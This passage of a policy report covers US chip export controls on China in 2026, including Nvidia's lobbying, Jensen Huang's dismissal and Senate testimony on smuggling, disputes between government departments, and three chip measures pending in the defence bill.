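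A lead could also help by giving a country room to pause. A country that is eight months ahead could pause for six and still be in front, provided its rival didn't speed up or copy its work. With no lead, each government would fear that stopping meant losing. But a country with room to pause might not use it. Amodei's 2025 essay presents a temporary lead mainly as something that could become lasting.

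The controls may also make agreement with China harder. A joint slowdown would leave China behind, so Chinese officials could suspect that Washington was using safety as an excuse to keep it there. Amodei wrote openly that the United States and its allies might gain a "commanding and long-lasting lead". Chinese officials would also distrust verification, since Beijing has already questioned Nvidia about hidden access to its chips. And if the controls push China to build its own complete chip supply chain, a later agreement would have to cover millions of chips that no American company had tracked.

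Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections or limits on dangerous training. That would work only if Beijing believed the relaxation would last, and the history of the H20 gives it reason to doubt that.

### Nvidia's lobbying

CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a campaign costing nearly $10.5 million to preserve the chip industry's ability to sell technology to China. The campaign ran through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where Teter has long been a board member. According to the network's sources, he spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

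In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got the GAIN AI Act removed from that year's defence bill, The Business Times reports. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Yet Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 that America should "always have access to the most advanced chips first". A company can favour a principle and oppose a law that enforces it, but the lobbying shows that Nvidia wanted to decide for itself how to apply this one.

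Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration again in September 2026 to drop or soften the chip provisions in the next defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), but this time events went against them.

### Jensen Huang's departure, return and testimony

Jensen Huang lost his post as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, less than two weeks after he lost the post. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that President Trump telephoned him twice before the reinstatement. Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return.

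On 1 December House investigators questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. The Senate Banking Committee held its public hearing two days later. Warren said the main questions were how Huang had spent years raising profits by putting national security at risk, and why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told Nvidia to preserve all its records on the matter.

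Huang told Scott that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. In May of that year, he told reporters that there was no evidence of any diversion, but he could have learned of it afterward, so the dates alone don't prove that he misled anyone.

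In a carefully worded written statement, Huang denies, to the best of his belief, that Nvidia supplied restricted chips to anyone it thought "was diverting or would divert" them to China. Export law sets a stricter test, so Nvidia could be liable if it ignored warning signs, even if it sincerely trusted Megaspeed.

The hearing did not establish how many chips reached China, which McGuire considers the most important question. Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and had never given Alice Huang confidential information. He argued that smuggling is too complex for any company to stop alone and offered to share information with the government.

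The affair changed the politics of export controls more than the evidence about them. Republicans and Democrats who disagreed about selling to China could agree that Nvidia's own checks had failed. Scott endorsed the pending chip bills for the first time on the day of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes *Politico*.

### Rival departments and talks with Beijing

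The dispute also exists within the administration. BIS normally writes its own rules, but the Commerce Department credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with the rule on remote access, which came out as Lutnick faced growing criticism over smuggling. Other parts of the government seem to have taken over some of Commerce's role, though the public record doesn't show who argued for what. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

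Officials sometimes play down the role of chips in talks with China. Brookings reports that after Trump met Xi Jinping in May 2026, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls had not been a major topic. Trump said China had bought no H200s "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop their own. But Washington had already suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a truce over Chinese rare earths, and it held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid friction.

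Bargaining of this kind can be worthwhile, since American manufacturers need rare earths. But Beijing learns which restrictions it can remove by threatening to withhold its own supplies. Companies also find it harder to plan when a rule may depend on the next summit, and foreign governments may doubt that a control is essential to security if Washington trades it away.

### The bills in Congress

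Three measures in the annual defence bill would limit that freedom to bargain. The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks leads, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If the president signed it in December 2026, the ban would last until about June 2028 at the earliest. BIS already presumes it will refuse licences for these chips, so the immediate effect would be small. But the administration could not reverse that policy during the ban, as it did with the H20 and H200. The bill would also give Congress power over exports of advanced chips.

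The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. In early December McGuire described it as banning exports of all of ASML's immersion lithography machines there. The version in the defence bill is softer, but McGuire says it would still forbid the use of American technology in several important tools that companies can currently sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Foreign toolmakers that depend on American parts would then have to stop those sales or redesign their machines.

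The third measure, the Chip Security Act, covers chip tracking. The defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. BIS's November rule already does much of this, but a later administration can withdraw a rule more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

Beijing called the three measures a threat to global supply chains as soon as lawmakers moved to put them into the defence bill in July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on the final text.
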